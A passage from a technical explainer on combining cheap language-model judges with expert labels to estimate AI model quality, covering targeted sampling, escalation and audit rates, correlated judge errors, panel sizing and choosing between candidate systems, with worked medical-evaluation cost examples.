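| Chance of a physician label (π) | 4.6% | 18.3% |
| Judge scores | 5,130 | 1,280 |
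| Physician labels | 234 | 234 |
| Cases each label stands for | 22 | 5.5 |

Disagreement is 16 times as common on hard answers, so experts label them at four times the rate. This gives a standard error of 1.21 points, compared with 1.49 when experts check the same uncalibrated verdicts at a fixed rate. The rule achieves the same precision as fixed-rate checking at 66% of the cost.

The saving depends on how much the judge's error rate varies. If the judge were wrong on 8.75% of easy answers and 15% of hard ones, its overall error rate would still be 10%, but targeting would save only about 1%.

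The cap matters when the judge is poor relative to the variation in the labels. For the improved model, whose answers physicians pass 95% of the time, the fixed-rate rule for raw verdicts led to ignoring the judge. If the judge's errors divide between easy and hard answers in the same way, the active rule sends physicians every hard answer and 43% of the easy ones, and costs 86% as much as using physicians alone for the same precision.

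An overseer with no measure of difficulty can choose cases using the judge's verdict. In the original medical example, after calibration, the rule has physicians label 3.9% of the answers the judge passes and 11.2% of those it fails. This reduces the standard error from 1.32 to 1.17 points at no extra cost. The rule favours failed answers here. The earlier calculation for single answers favoured passed ones because it treated letting a bad answer through as 20 times as bad as blocking a good one, whereas an average counts both mistakes equally.

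### How much targeting has gained in practice

When Angelopoulos and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, the active rule did little better than a fixed rate. Their cheap judge gave a probability *G* that GPT-4's answer would win, and they used *G*(1 − *G*) as the estimate of *u*. This formula is right if the probabilities are accurate, but the estimates varied too little across questions for targeting to help much.

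To test the effect of more variation, they kept only the quarters of comparisons with the lowest and highest estimated uncertainty. On this easy/hard split, the active rule reached a typical error of 5 points with about half the budget needed for expensive labels alone, and its lead over the fixed rate was much larger. The researchers built the split to favour targeting, so the result indicates the possible gain more than the typical one.

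They also tried attributed question answering, in which a system must answer correctly and cite a supporting document. Here the expensive labels came from people, and the judge was an older language model that estimated only whether the document supported the answer. Again the active rule did only slightly better than a fixed rate.

These runs started with no earlier data on the judge. People labelled all of the first 200 cases, and those labels were used to recalibrate the judge and set the sampling rates. The labels still counted towards the final estimate, but they couldn't be targeted at particular cases. At the medical prices, they would cost $4,000, or 40% of the budget. In the GPT-4 comparison, reusing settings from comparisons between other models worked better than starting afresh.

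Finally, they ran an "oracle" version of the rule that used the judge's actual error on every case. It often did far better than the practical version, even on datasets where the practical version gained little. So the rule is sound, and the hard part is predicting which cases the judge will get wrong.

Other experiments also found small gains. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the public code for *Active Statistical Inference* on a post-election survey. The original rule gave equal weight to uncertainty and to a constant rate. Dropping uncertainty made the confidence intervals slightly narrower, and results on three other datasets were similar. Sfyraki and Wang also prove that a learning rule settles on a constant rate at the budget limit. The proof covers only rules that ignore the case at hand, so it doesn't rule out gains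 from a good measure of difficulty.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derived a similar rule for choosing which pairwise comparisons to label when ranking models. It favours comparisons on which people disagree and those that most affect the ranking. In simulations with a budget of 2,000 labels, it cut squared error by 4% to 15% compared with random labelling, depending on the kind of ranking, but the margins of error overlapped.

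### Escalating when the judge is unsure

Many overseers accept the judge's verdict when its confidence is high and escalate the other cases, instead of sampling. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. In its system, a case goes to a stronger model when the judge's confidence is too low, and stays unjudged if the strongest model's confidence is also too low. An overseer could send the unjudged cases to experts.

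The threshold comes from a calibration set, usually 500 cases with human labels. Suppose the target is 90% agreement. The procedure starts with a very high threshold, such as 99.9% confidence, and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human labels on cases above that threshold. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that holds with 90% probability. If the limit is below 10%, the procedure lowers the threshold and repeats the test, stopping at the first failure. With 5 disagreements in 100 cases, the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold can go lower. With 7 in 100, the limit is 11.5%, and the test fails even though the observed agreement of 93% meets the target. Because the tests run in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, they need no further correction for multiple testing.

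The method also needs a measure of confidence that tracks how often humans agree with the judge. The judges' own probabilities were badly overconfident. On one set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4's stated confidence differed from its rate of agreement with humans by an average of 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one person's preferences, and averaged the results. This cut the gap to under 10 points. Disagreement among different judges can also indicate low confidence, though less reliably if they share mistakes.

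They tested a sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of them. The sequence met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as designed. A simpler method, which accepted any threshold that met the target on the calibration set, succeeded in only 54% of splits with GPT-4.

The tradeoff was lower coverage, since the sequence judged only 63% of the comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons, an overseer would have to send about 3,700 to experts, on top of the 500 calibration labels, so experts would still account for nearly all of the cost. The labels for these escalated cases would also be less reliable than average. When several people rated the same comparison, an average of 90% agreed with the majority on cases the judges had accepted, but only 82% on those they had declined.

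The guarantee covers average agreement across accepted cases, not agreement on any particular case or topic, so a judge that meets a 90% target could still be wrong on most questions about drug doses if those are rare. It also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from some models and judging answers from others, and the judge still met the target in more than 90% of runs. A more basic assumption is that disagreement falls as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this can fail in practice, and trains a separate confidence estimator to reduce the problem.

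### What escalation hides

Escalation can be a sensible way to decide single cases and still give a misleading picture of the model. Suppose the medical judge scores 10,000 answers and physicians read all 2,600 that it fails, for $52,000. They pass 800, or 31%. An overseer who relied only on the physicians' labels would estimate the model's pass rate at 31%, when it is 80%, and the judge's error rate at 31%, when it is 10% across all answers.

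Combining the physicians' verdicts with the judge's passes gives 82%, which is closer but still too high because it counts 200 bad answers that the judge passed. Physicians would never find these by reviewing only the answers the judge fails. If the judge began to pass every bad answer, it would fail only 800 good ones, and physicians would pass all of them. The combined pass rate would then rise to 100%, although the true rate would still be 80%.

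Sampling by uncertainty has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the medical judge reports 99.99% confidence on one answer in 20, but physicians disagree with it on 20% of those answers. The square-root rule gives each of these answers a 0.29% chance of being labeled, so each label represents about 346 cases. In the easy/hard example, if these confident errors made up half of the judge's errors on easy answers, the standard error would rise from 1.21 to 2.5 points, which is higher than with physicians alone.

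A single study would rarely reveal the problem, because about five in six would sample none of these errors. Those studies would also report misleadingly narrow margins of error. In the remaining sixth, one disagreement would move the estimate by about 5 points.

### A minimum audit rate

The remedy is to give every case at least a small random chance of an expert label, however confident the judge is. For the overseer who escalates all the fails, this means auditing a random share of the 7,400 passes and weighting each audited answer by the inverse of that share:

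| Audit rate for passes | Physician labels | Cost | Bad answers found, on average | Typical error in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 | $1,480 | 2 | 1.4 points |
| 5% | 370 | $7,400 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 1,480 | $29,600 | 40 | 0.3 points |

A 5% audit adds 14% to the physicians' bill and removes the bias. A 1% audit also removes it on average, but has a 13% chance of missing all 200 bad answers.

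A minimum sampling rate costs even less when the overseer is already sampling. In the example with the overconfident judge, a minimum of 3% brings the standard error back down from 2.5 to 1.27 points. If the judge's confidence had been justified, the minimum would have wasted about nine labels, or $175. Frauen and colleagues build a minimum rate into their rule and warn that estimates become unstable when some cases have a very small chance of being sampled.

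The overseer can also mix the active rule with a uniform rate. In the easy/hard example, an equal mix raises the cost of a given precision by about 9% if the overseer's estimates of difficulty are right, but they are often wrong. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best weight on the uniform rate had a median of 0.75 when sampling by uncertainty.

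Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose the mix of uniform and confidence-based sampling. They label an initial batch, estimate how the model's errors vary, and pick the mix with the smallest worst-case variance, allowing for a set amount of error in those estimates. The less they trust the estimates, the closer the mix comes to uniform. They tested the method on political bias, politeness and misinformation, using GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence. Sampling by confidence alone often gave wide intervals, while the mixed rule was almost never worse than uniform or confidence-based sampling. The result depends on how much error the overseer allows for, and a poor choice can leave the mix too close to uniform or to confidence-based sampling.

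### Sharing one budget across tasks

An overseer may need a separate estimate for each of many tasks, such as a model's accuracy in every medical specialty. Neyman's rule still applies, with the importance of each task in place of its size:

labels for a task ∝ √(importance × residual variance / price of a label)

The residual variances are unknown at first, so Ye and colleagues learn them while spending the budget. They buy three labels for each task, then buy each further label where it is likely to reduce the total error most per dollar. They add a bonus for tasks with few labels, because a hard task can look easy if the judge and the experts happen to agree on the first few cases.

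In simulations with 100 tasks, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey of 68 questions, with GPT-4.1-mini predicting each person's answers, it used at most 4.5% fewer. The survey left less room for improvement because an even split came within about 10% of the best possible allocation, compared with 36% in the simulation.

With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 a question, an even split was more accurate than adaptive allocation, mainly because of yes/no questions. When the early answers to a question happened to be nearly all the same, its estimated variance fell and the method stopped collecting labels for it while the estimate was still inaccurate. Adaptive allocation is more useful when tasks differ in importance or price as well as difficulty. In scenarios where all three varied together, it cut the error by up to 40% compared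 with an even split.

### Leaving out scores that carry no information

Knowing where the judge is weak can also improve the estimate after the experts have labelled their cases. The tuned estimate uses one weight, λ, for all the judge's scores, so scores from cases where the judge is useless reduce the benefit of the rest. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an extreme example in which predictions rise with the true value on one half of the cases and fall with it on the other. The overall correlation is zero, so the best single weight is zero and the predictions appear useless. Using them on only one half of the cases removes up to 16% of the variance. The estimate stays unbiased because the same restriction applies to labelled and unlabelled cases.

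Suppose the medical judge is as good as before on half of the answers but passes 74% of the other half at random, and physicians pass 80% of each half. Across all the answers ρ² is 0.13, so even unlimited judge scores would remove only 13% of the variance. Using only the scores from the first half, after subtracting their average on that half, would remove 27%. Under Neyman's rule, physicians would then label answers in the second half about 1.5 times as often as those in the first, because only physicians' labels provide information about the second half.

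Xu and Sun estimate the informative region from the labelled data and prove that this works well when few cases lie near its boundary. With only a few dozen labels, a region can look informative by chance, so it is safer to define the regions in advance, for example by medical specialty.

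## Allowing for judges that make the same mistakes

An overseer who can't tell where one judge is weak might ask nine, and skip the physician if they all pass an answer. Nine scores cost only $0.90 at the medical prices. How much the extra scores help depends on the *error correlation*, r, which measures how strongly two raters' errors are related across cases. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when each rater's error exactly predicts the other's.

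### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose *k* judges score the same case, each judge's error has a variance of σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their total error is the sum of *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the total error by *k*, and therefore its variance by *k*²:

variance of the average error = σ²/*k* + rσ² × (*k* − 1)/*k*

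More judges shrink the first term towards zero, while the second grows towards rσ². Independent judges would have an average error with a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the *effective number of judges* is σ² divided by the variance above:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)r)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r = 2.5. The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case, because averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

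The formula comes from survey statistics and appears in Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Neighbours tend to be alike, so ten interviews in one street reveal less about a city than ten spread across it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for decision-makers who consult several sources. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limits on their combined precision can be surprisingly tight.

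For example, if Var(H) and each judge's error variance both equal 1, and the errors are unrelated to the expert labels, a panel with an effective number of judges *m* has an average error variance of 1/*m*. Its ρ² is then *m*/(*m* + 1), and using the panel reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to 1/(1 − ρ²) = *m* + 1. This factor is at most 10 for nine independent judges, about 3 for nine judges with r = 0.4, and 3.5 for an unlimited number of judges with that correlation.

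Those figures treat judge scores as free. At $0.10 a score and $20 a physician label, the best split of the budget gives these costs, relative to buying the same precision from physicians alone:

| Judges scoring each case | Effective number at r = 0.4 | Relative cost at r = 0.4 | Relative cost if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 50% | 37% |
| 9 | 2.1 | 55% | 27% |
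| 30 | 2.4 | 75% | 31% |

With independent errors, the cheapest panel has about 12 judges. When the correlation between judges' errors is r = 0.4, the cheapest panel has three or four. At that correlation, a panel of nine is barely better than a single judge, and a panel of 30 is worse than a single judge.

### A judge and an expert with different accuracy

Raters are rarely equally accurate, and an expert can err too. Take as the target the view that a large group of experts would reach, and let σ<sub>E</sub> and σ<sub>J</sub> be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of one expert's error and one judge's error. If neither rater is biased, the weighted average with the smallest error gives the judge a weight of

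(σ<sub>E</sub>² − rσ<sub>E</sub>σ<sub>J</sub>) / (σ<sub>E</sub>² + σ<sub>J</sub>² − 2rσ<sub>E</sub>σ<sub>J</sub>)

and the expert the rest. The variance of its error is

σ<sub>E</sub>²σ<sub>J</sub>²(1 − r²) / (σ<sub>E</sub>² + σ<sub>J</sub>² − 2rσ<sub>E</sub>σ<sub>J</sub>)

Suppose the judge's typical error is twice the expert's. If their errors are independent, the judge's score gets a weight of 0.2, and including it lowers the error variance by 20%. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.25, the reduction is only 6%. At r = 0.5, the judge's score gets zero weight because its error is the expert's error plus unrelated noise, so it adds no information to the expert's label.

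When r is above 0.5, the judge's weight is negative. At r = 0.8, the judge exaggerates the expert's errors, so when it scores an answer higher than the expert does, the expert has probably scored it too high as well. The best estimate is then four thirds of the expert's score minus one third of the judge's, which again lowers the variance by 20%. But if r is actually 0.5, these weights raise the variance by a third. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, an earlier paper in the same tradition, also found that the combined judgment is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. An overseer without a good estimate of r should avoid negative weights.

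### When two judges agree on one answer

Agreement between judges can also replace an expert's review of a single case. Suppose half of the answers to some type of question are bad, and two judges each correctly classify 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and the chance that both are right is 81%, so an answer that both pass has a 1/82, or 1.2%, chance of being bad. An error correlation of 0.4 raises both of these chances by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.6 percentage points, so an answer that both pass then has a 4.6/89.2, or 5.2%, chance of being bad.

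At the earlier costs of $1,000 for passing a bad answer, $50 for blocking a good one and $20 for consulting a perfect expert, the expert is worth consulting when the chance of a bad answer is between 2% and 60%. At 1.2%, the expert's verdict is worth $12, so the overseer should pass the answer without it. At 5.2%, the verdict is worth $47, so the overseer should pay for it. An overseer who wrongly assumes that the judges' errors are independent will pass answers with a 5.2% chance of being bad and lose an average of $52 on each.

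The same reasoning shows what a second judge is worth in the medical example, where 80% of the answers are good. Physicians read the answers on which the judges disagree, 20% of which are bad. They read the answers that both judges pass only if more than 2% of those are bad. For 1,000 answers, the costs are:

| Judges | Bad answers that every judge passes | Answers physicians read | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
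| One | 20 | 740 | $18,900 |
| Two, independent | 2 | 180 | $6,200 |
| Two, r = 0.4 | 9 | 108 | $13,400 |
| Two, r = 0.7 | 15 | 767 | $18,500 |

After its $100 cost, the second judge saves $12,700 if its errors are independent of the first judge's, $5,500 at r = 0.4 and about $400 at r = 0.7. Once r exceeds about 0.68, a pass from both judges is no longer enough to skip the physician's review.

Correlation makes the expert more valuable here because it leaves more doubt about answers that would otherwise look safe. It lowers the expert's value when the added doubt makes blocking the clear choice. Suppose 98% of answers are bad, as they might be for a known type of attack on the model. An answer that two independent judges pass still has a 38% chance of being bad, and asking an expert about it is worth $31. At r = 0.4, the chance is 73% and asking is worth only $14, so the overseer should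 block the answer without asking.

An expert's verdict is also worth less if experts and judges overlook the same things. In the first example, where r = 0.4 and the chance of a bad answer is 5.2%, the verdict of an expert who misses 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones would be worth about $38. But the bad answers that get past two judges may have the subtlest mistakes. If the expert misses half of those answers, the verdict is worth $17, less than the fee. De Kluyver, Carraway and Pessemier (1985), in *Evaluating correlated outcomes and sources of new information*, found that different assumptions about correlation can lead to contradictory conclusions about what further information is worth, and advised analysts to state their assumptions.

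### How much real judges overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families overlap, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three language inference datasets. In two datasets, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the third, they picked the better of two explanations for what had happened in a short story. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people who had labelled the item.

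The average error correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. The first five judges provided 90% of this effective number. On the first dataset, all nine were wrong about 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

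The panel did little or no better than its best member. Its majority vote was right on 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of items in the three datasets, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. But an overseer can't just use the best judge, because they need human labels to know which one it is. It was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Kohli also picked the best judges on the same items used to score them, which slightly inflates their accuracy.

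Judges from different companies were nearly as alike as judges from the same company. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or adding randomness barely changed the effective number of judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it from 2.2 to 1.9.

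These items were harder to settle than most because Kohli drew equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among the human raters. In the first dataset, fewer than a fifth of the items had at least 80% agreement. Any two raters will tend to err together on a disputed item, even if they have nothing in common. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But difficulty doesn't explain most of the overlap between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Even on the items that people found easy, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

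*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three datasets with 32 mostly newer models from ten developers. By Kohli's measure, the larger panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 judges. But counting each verdict as right or wrong discards information when people disagree. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a panel that splits in the same proportions matches human opinion exactly, yet 40% of its votes count as errors.

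They therefore asked how many randomly drawn human labels per item would match the full spread of human opinion as closely as the panel did. They found 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 on the three datasets. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A third measure, the number of independent human raters whose errors would be as varied as the panel's, gave 4.2 to 6.5. More varied errors don't necessarily make the average more accurate. Li and colleagues constructed a panel of four whose errors became more varied while its squared error rose by 25%. The first two measures are therefore better suited to an overseer who plans to average the scores.

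Both studies used labels from large groups of ordinary raters rather than experts, and neither involved long answers that take specialist knowledge to check. Li and colleagues also had a different panel of 32 judge whether online comments were toxic, and by Kohli's measure that panel was worth only 1.7 judges. Large panels are therefore worth about two judges beyond language inference too, but the number might differ in medicine or law.

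Judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested for this with Jev, the judge that writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of rated texts and compared them with three ordinary language-model judges' verdicts on the same items. In 96% of those verdicts, the judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched. With a second judge of Jev's type, the figures were 86% and 48%.

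Many of these confident errors may not be clear mistakes, since 62 of the 72 from sets with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed. The overlap still limited what the overseer could gain from a *cascade*, which sends a cheap judge's uncertain cases to a more expensive judge. Cascades starting with Jev often matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. But with the three ordinary judges as the second stage, they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold on the test items. A cascade therefore mainly saves on judge fees, which are already a small part of a budget that includes physicians.

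### Measuring the correlation in a pilot

The overseer can measure how correlated the judges' errors are by comparing their verdicts with the expert labels in a pilot. The verdicts alone aren't enough, because two judges that always agree might both be right. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about 30% of the time. Judges that are wrong 10% of the time make only about 20 errors each on 200 cases, so a measured correlation of 0.4 between two of them has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. The average over several pairs of judges is more precise.

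Noise in the expert labels makes the judges' errors look more alike than they are. If an expert gives one answer an unusually low mark, every judge appears to have overrated that answer. Suppose two judges have unrelated errors with a variance of 1, and the expert's labels contain noise with a variance of 1. The differences between each judge's scores and the expert's labels will then have a correlation of 0.5. That figure is correct for an overseer who wants to predict this expert's labels, but it doesn't show whether the judges make the same mistakes.

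Two experts per case solve the problem, as long as the experts don't share errors. The overseer compares the first judge with one expert and the second judge with the other, so neither expert's noise enters both differences. The covariance of the two differences then comes only from the judges' errors. If the overseer instead compares one judge with both experts, the covariance of those differences is that judge's error variance, without the experts' noise. The overseer can then calculate the correlation between the judges' errors from their covariance and the two judges' variances.

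### Errors shared with the model being judged

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it is judging, and so fail to notice them. Suppose another model is as good as the one in the medical example, but its mistakes are more like the judge's. The judge passes 30% of its bad answers instead of 10%, which raises its score from 74% to 78%. Of the answers that pass, 7.7% are bad instead of 2.7%, and a perfect expert's verdict on one of them is worth $46 instead of $27. A pilot on the first model would not detect these differences.

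Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the similarity among accurate models, because these models would agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

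Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and the overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. They advise calibrating every pairing of judge and model with true labels. That is expensive with many pairings, but the overseer can reuse the expert labels on a model's outputs to check every judge that scores them.

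Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges in a more typical role. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The models had also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which showed each model's accuracy and how often its answers matched the judge's beyond what their accuracy would predict. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as right, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small model scored 41% in multiple choice and Llama scored 51%.

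All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65. They point out that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it less capable. The adjustment may also have missed some real differences in quality, because multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of free-text answers. But shared mistakes would produce this pattern, and whatever the cause, a judge from another company still needs checking against experts.

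Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the errors of more capable models were more alike. If that continues, panels will lose value as their members improve. When r rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the ceiling on the effective number of judges falls from 2.5 to 1.7. If each judge's error variance stays at 1, even unlimited free scores then cut the number of expert labels needed 2.7-fold instead of 3.5-fold. But more capable judges also make fewer errors, which makes their scores more useful, so the overseer needs to measure both how large the judges' errors are and how strongly they correlate.

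### Buying repeated scores

The effective-number formula also applies to repeated scores from one judge. The correlation between their errors is the share of the error variance that recurs on every request. If that share is 80%, an unlimited number of scores is equivalent to 1.25 independent ones.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* describes how to divide requests among cases when some cases' scores vary more than others. The method makes a few requests for each case, then sends each further request to the case with the highest score variance divided by its number of requests so far. The number of requests for each case ends up roughly proportional to its variance. This minimises the largest error on any one case, whereas Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation instead of the variance to minimise the error of the overall average.

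The experiment used 1,000 answers that two small models had each rated 30 times, and drew from those stored ratings at random. For GPT-4.1 nano's ratings of helpfulness and correctness, 50,000 adaptive requests gave about the same largest error as 100,000 spread evenly. The savings were smaller for ratings of complexity. But error here means the distance from the judge's own average score, so it doesn't include mistakes that the judge makes every time. Fifty requests per answer would cost $5 at the medical judge's price, a quarter of the price of a physician's label, and wouldn't reduce those recurring mistakes at all.

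Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to several judges with different prices. They spend all the money for a given case on the judge with the lowest price multiplied by score variance. If one judge costs $0.10 and has a variance of 4, while another costs $1 and has a variance of 1, the overseer can spend $1 on ten scores from the cheap judge, whose average has a variance of 0.4, or on one score from the expensive judge, with a variance of 1, so the cheap judge is the better choice.

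The rule assumes that every judge is unbiased and that all scores are independent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real judges may satisfy neither condition, although calibration could bring them closer. If the cheap judge also has a recurring error with a variance of 1, the average of its ten scores has an error variance of 1.4, and the expensive judge is the better buy, provided that it has little recurring error of its own. An overseer can estimate the random part of a judge's error from repeated requests, but needs expert labels to estimate the recurring part.

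### Voting rules that allow for shared errors

If some judges overlap more than others, the overseer can give less weight to those that mostly repeat the rest. But when all the judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, equal weights are already the best, so no weighted average can exceed the ceiling of 1/r.

In Kohli's experiments, reweighting judges' votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli first simulated judges with the same error rates as the real ones but independent errors. On the first dataset, the simulated judges' majority vote was right on about 94% of the items, compared with 72% for the real judges. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes alone, closed at most 11% of this gap on any dataset. Weighting by the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one set of chatbot comparisons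 but did worse than an ordinary majority vote on one of the language datasets.

Some methods do more than change the weights. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models how often each pair of judges votes together, and lets this differ between good and bad answers. If it is the same for both, a weighted vote with corrected weights is still the best rule. If it differs, the amount of agreement is also evidence of whether an answer is good. In the paper's extreme example, every judge passes half of the good answers and half of the bad ones, so a single vote is no evidence of quality. But most judges vote the same way on one kind of answer and split more evenly on the other. With enough judges, a rule that measures how lopsided the vote is can tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly, while a rule that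 assumes the judges are independent cannot tell them apart at all.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a similar gap can remain when every judge is better than chance. The judges sometimes all reach the same wrong verdict, and a rule that assumes independence treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence. Adding judges never removes these errors. The paper's method also beat standard voting rules with six judges on three real tasks: relevance, toxicity and summary quality. The proofs, however, cover rules that are already given the correct pattern of agreement among judges, and learning that pattern for rare bad answers could take many expert labels.

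In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate quality from other influences on judges' scores, such as a shared preference for long answers, without expert labels. They look for hidden factors that move several judges' scores together, then use only the factor their method identifies as quality. On 12 public benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

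It is hard to tell which factor represents quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues assume that it is the one with the strongest influence on the judges' scores. If length affects all the judges' scores more than correctness does, the method will treat length as quality and discard correctness. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when this assumption is in doubt. A few dozen expert labels may be enough, because the overseer only needs to identify the right factor, not estimate every judge's error rate.

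Kohli argues that methods of this kind face the same ceiling as reweighting, but didn't test them. The ceiling applies strictly only to averages of equally correlated scores, so it doesn't rule out a method that identifies and removes a shared cause. Landesberg and Narayan's calibration did something similar when it adjusted for answer length. An error with no visible cause, such as a false medical claim that all the models have learned, is much harder to remove without experts.

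### The case for a diverse panel

Pat Verga and colleagues argued for panels in a 2024 paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries*. According to Kohli, panels of smaller models from different developers outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli replies that the comparison was with the average individual judge, which a panel beats easily because individual quirks cancel out. The best judge is harder to beat. At r = 0.4, averaging nine judges gives an error variance 47% of a typical member's, so a single judge with a lower error variance than that would do better than the panel.

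An overseer who doesn't yet know which judge is best still has good reason to use a small panel, because a panel limits the effect of one bad choice and dilutes favouritism. If one judge in three overrates its own model by 8 points and the others don't, the panel's average overrates that model by less than 3. Goel and colleagues' findings suggest that the other judges may also favour that model a little, so the dilution could be smaller in practice.

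Li and colleagues suggest choosing panel members for how well they complement each other instead of for individual accuracy. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and considered every panel they could form by replacing one or two of them. On all four datasets, some of these panels had more varied errors and were slightly more accurate. The swaps they chose raised the third measure of effective size by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth, and those they added ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second.

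Li and colleagues chose the new panels from thousands of candidates, then tested them on the same items they had used to make the choice. An improvement of 0.1 to 1.1 points on 1,000 items is one to eleven items, which could easily be luck. The increase in variety is much larger and more likely to hold up on new items. An overseer who tries this should choose the panel on one half of the pilot and test it on the other.

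Adding an expert may do more for a panel than adding judges. For $20, an overseer with nine judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.4 can buy either 200 more judge scores on the same answer or one label from a physician who is no more accurate than a judge. The judge scores raise the effective number of judges by 0.34. The physician's label raises it by 1 if the physician's errors are unrelated to the judges', but by only 0.03 if they also have a 0.4 correlation with the judges'.

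## Finding the best of several candidate systems

Errors that judges share do less harm when the overseer only has to pick the best of several systems, as long as the errors affect every candidate equally. Bias that differs between candidates can still put the wrong one first.

Choosing the best system also requires precise estimates for fewer candidates than measuring every system does. If the best version of the medical model passes 85% of the time, physicians have to label about 80 answers from each version to separate it by three standard errors from one that passes 65%. Separating it from a version that passes 84% would take about 24,000 labels for each, and picking the wrong one would lower the pass rate by only one percentage point. The overseer should drop weak candidates cheaply, save the expert labels for those near the top, and stop once the remaining candidates differ too little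 to matter.

### How far judge scores can take a choice

Take two candidates and an overseer with no favourite. The overseer's belief about the difference between their true pass rates has a standard deviation of 5 points. The judge may also favour one of them, and the difference between its two biases has a standard deviation of 2 points. With unlimited judge scores, the overseer learns the sum of the true difference and the bias difference exactly, but can't tell the two apart:

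remaining variance = (5² × 2²) / (5² + 2²) = 3.4

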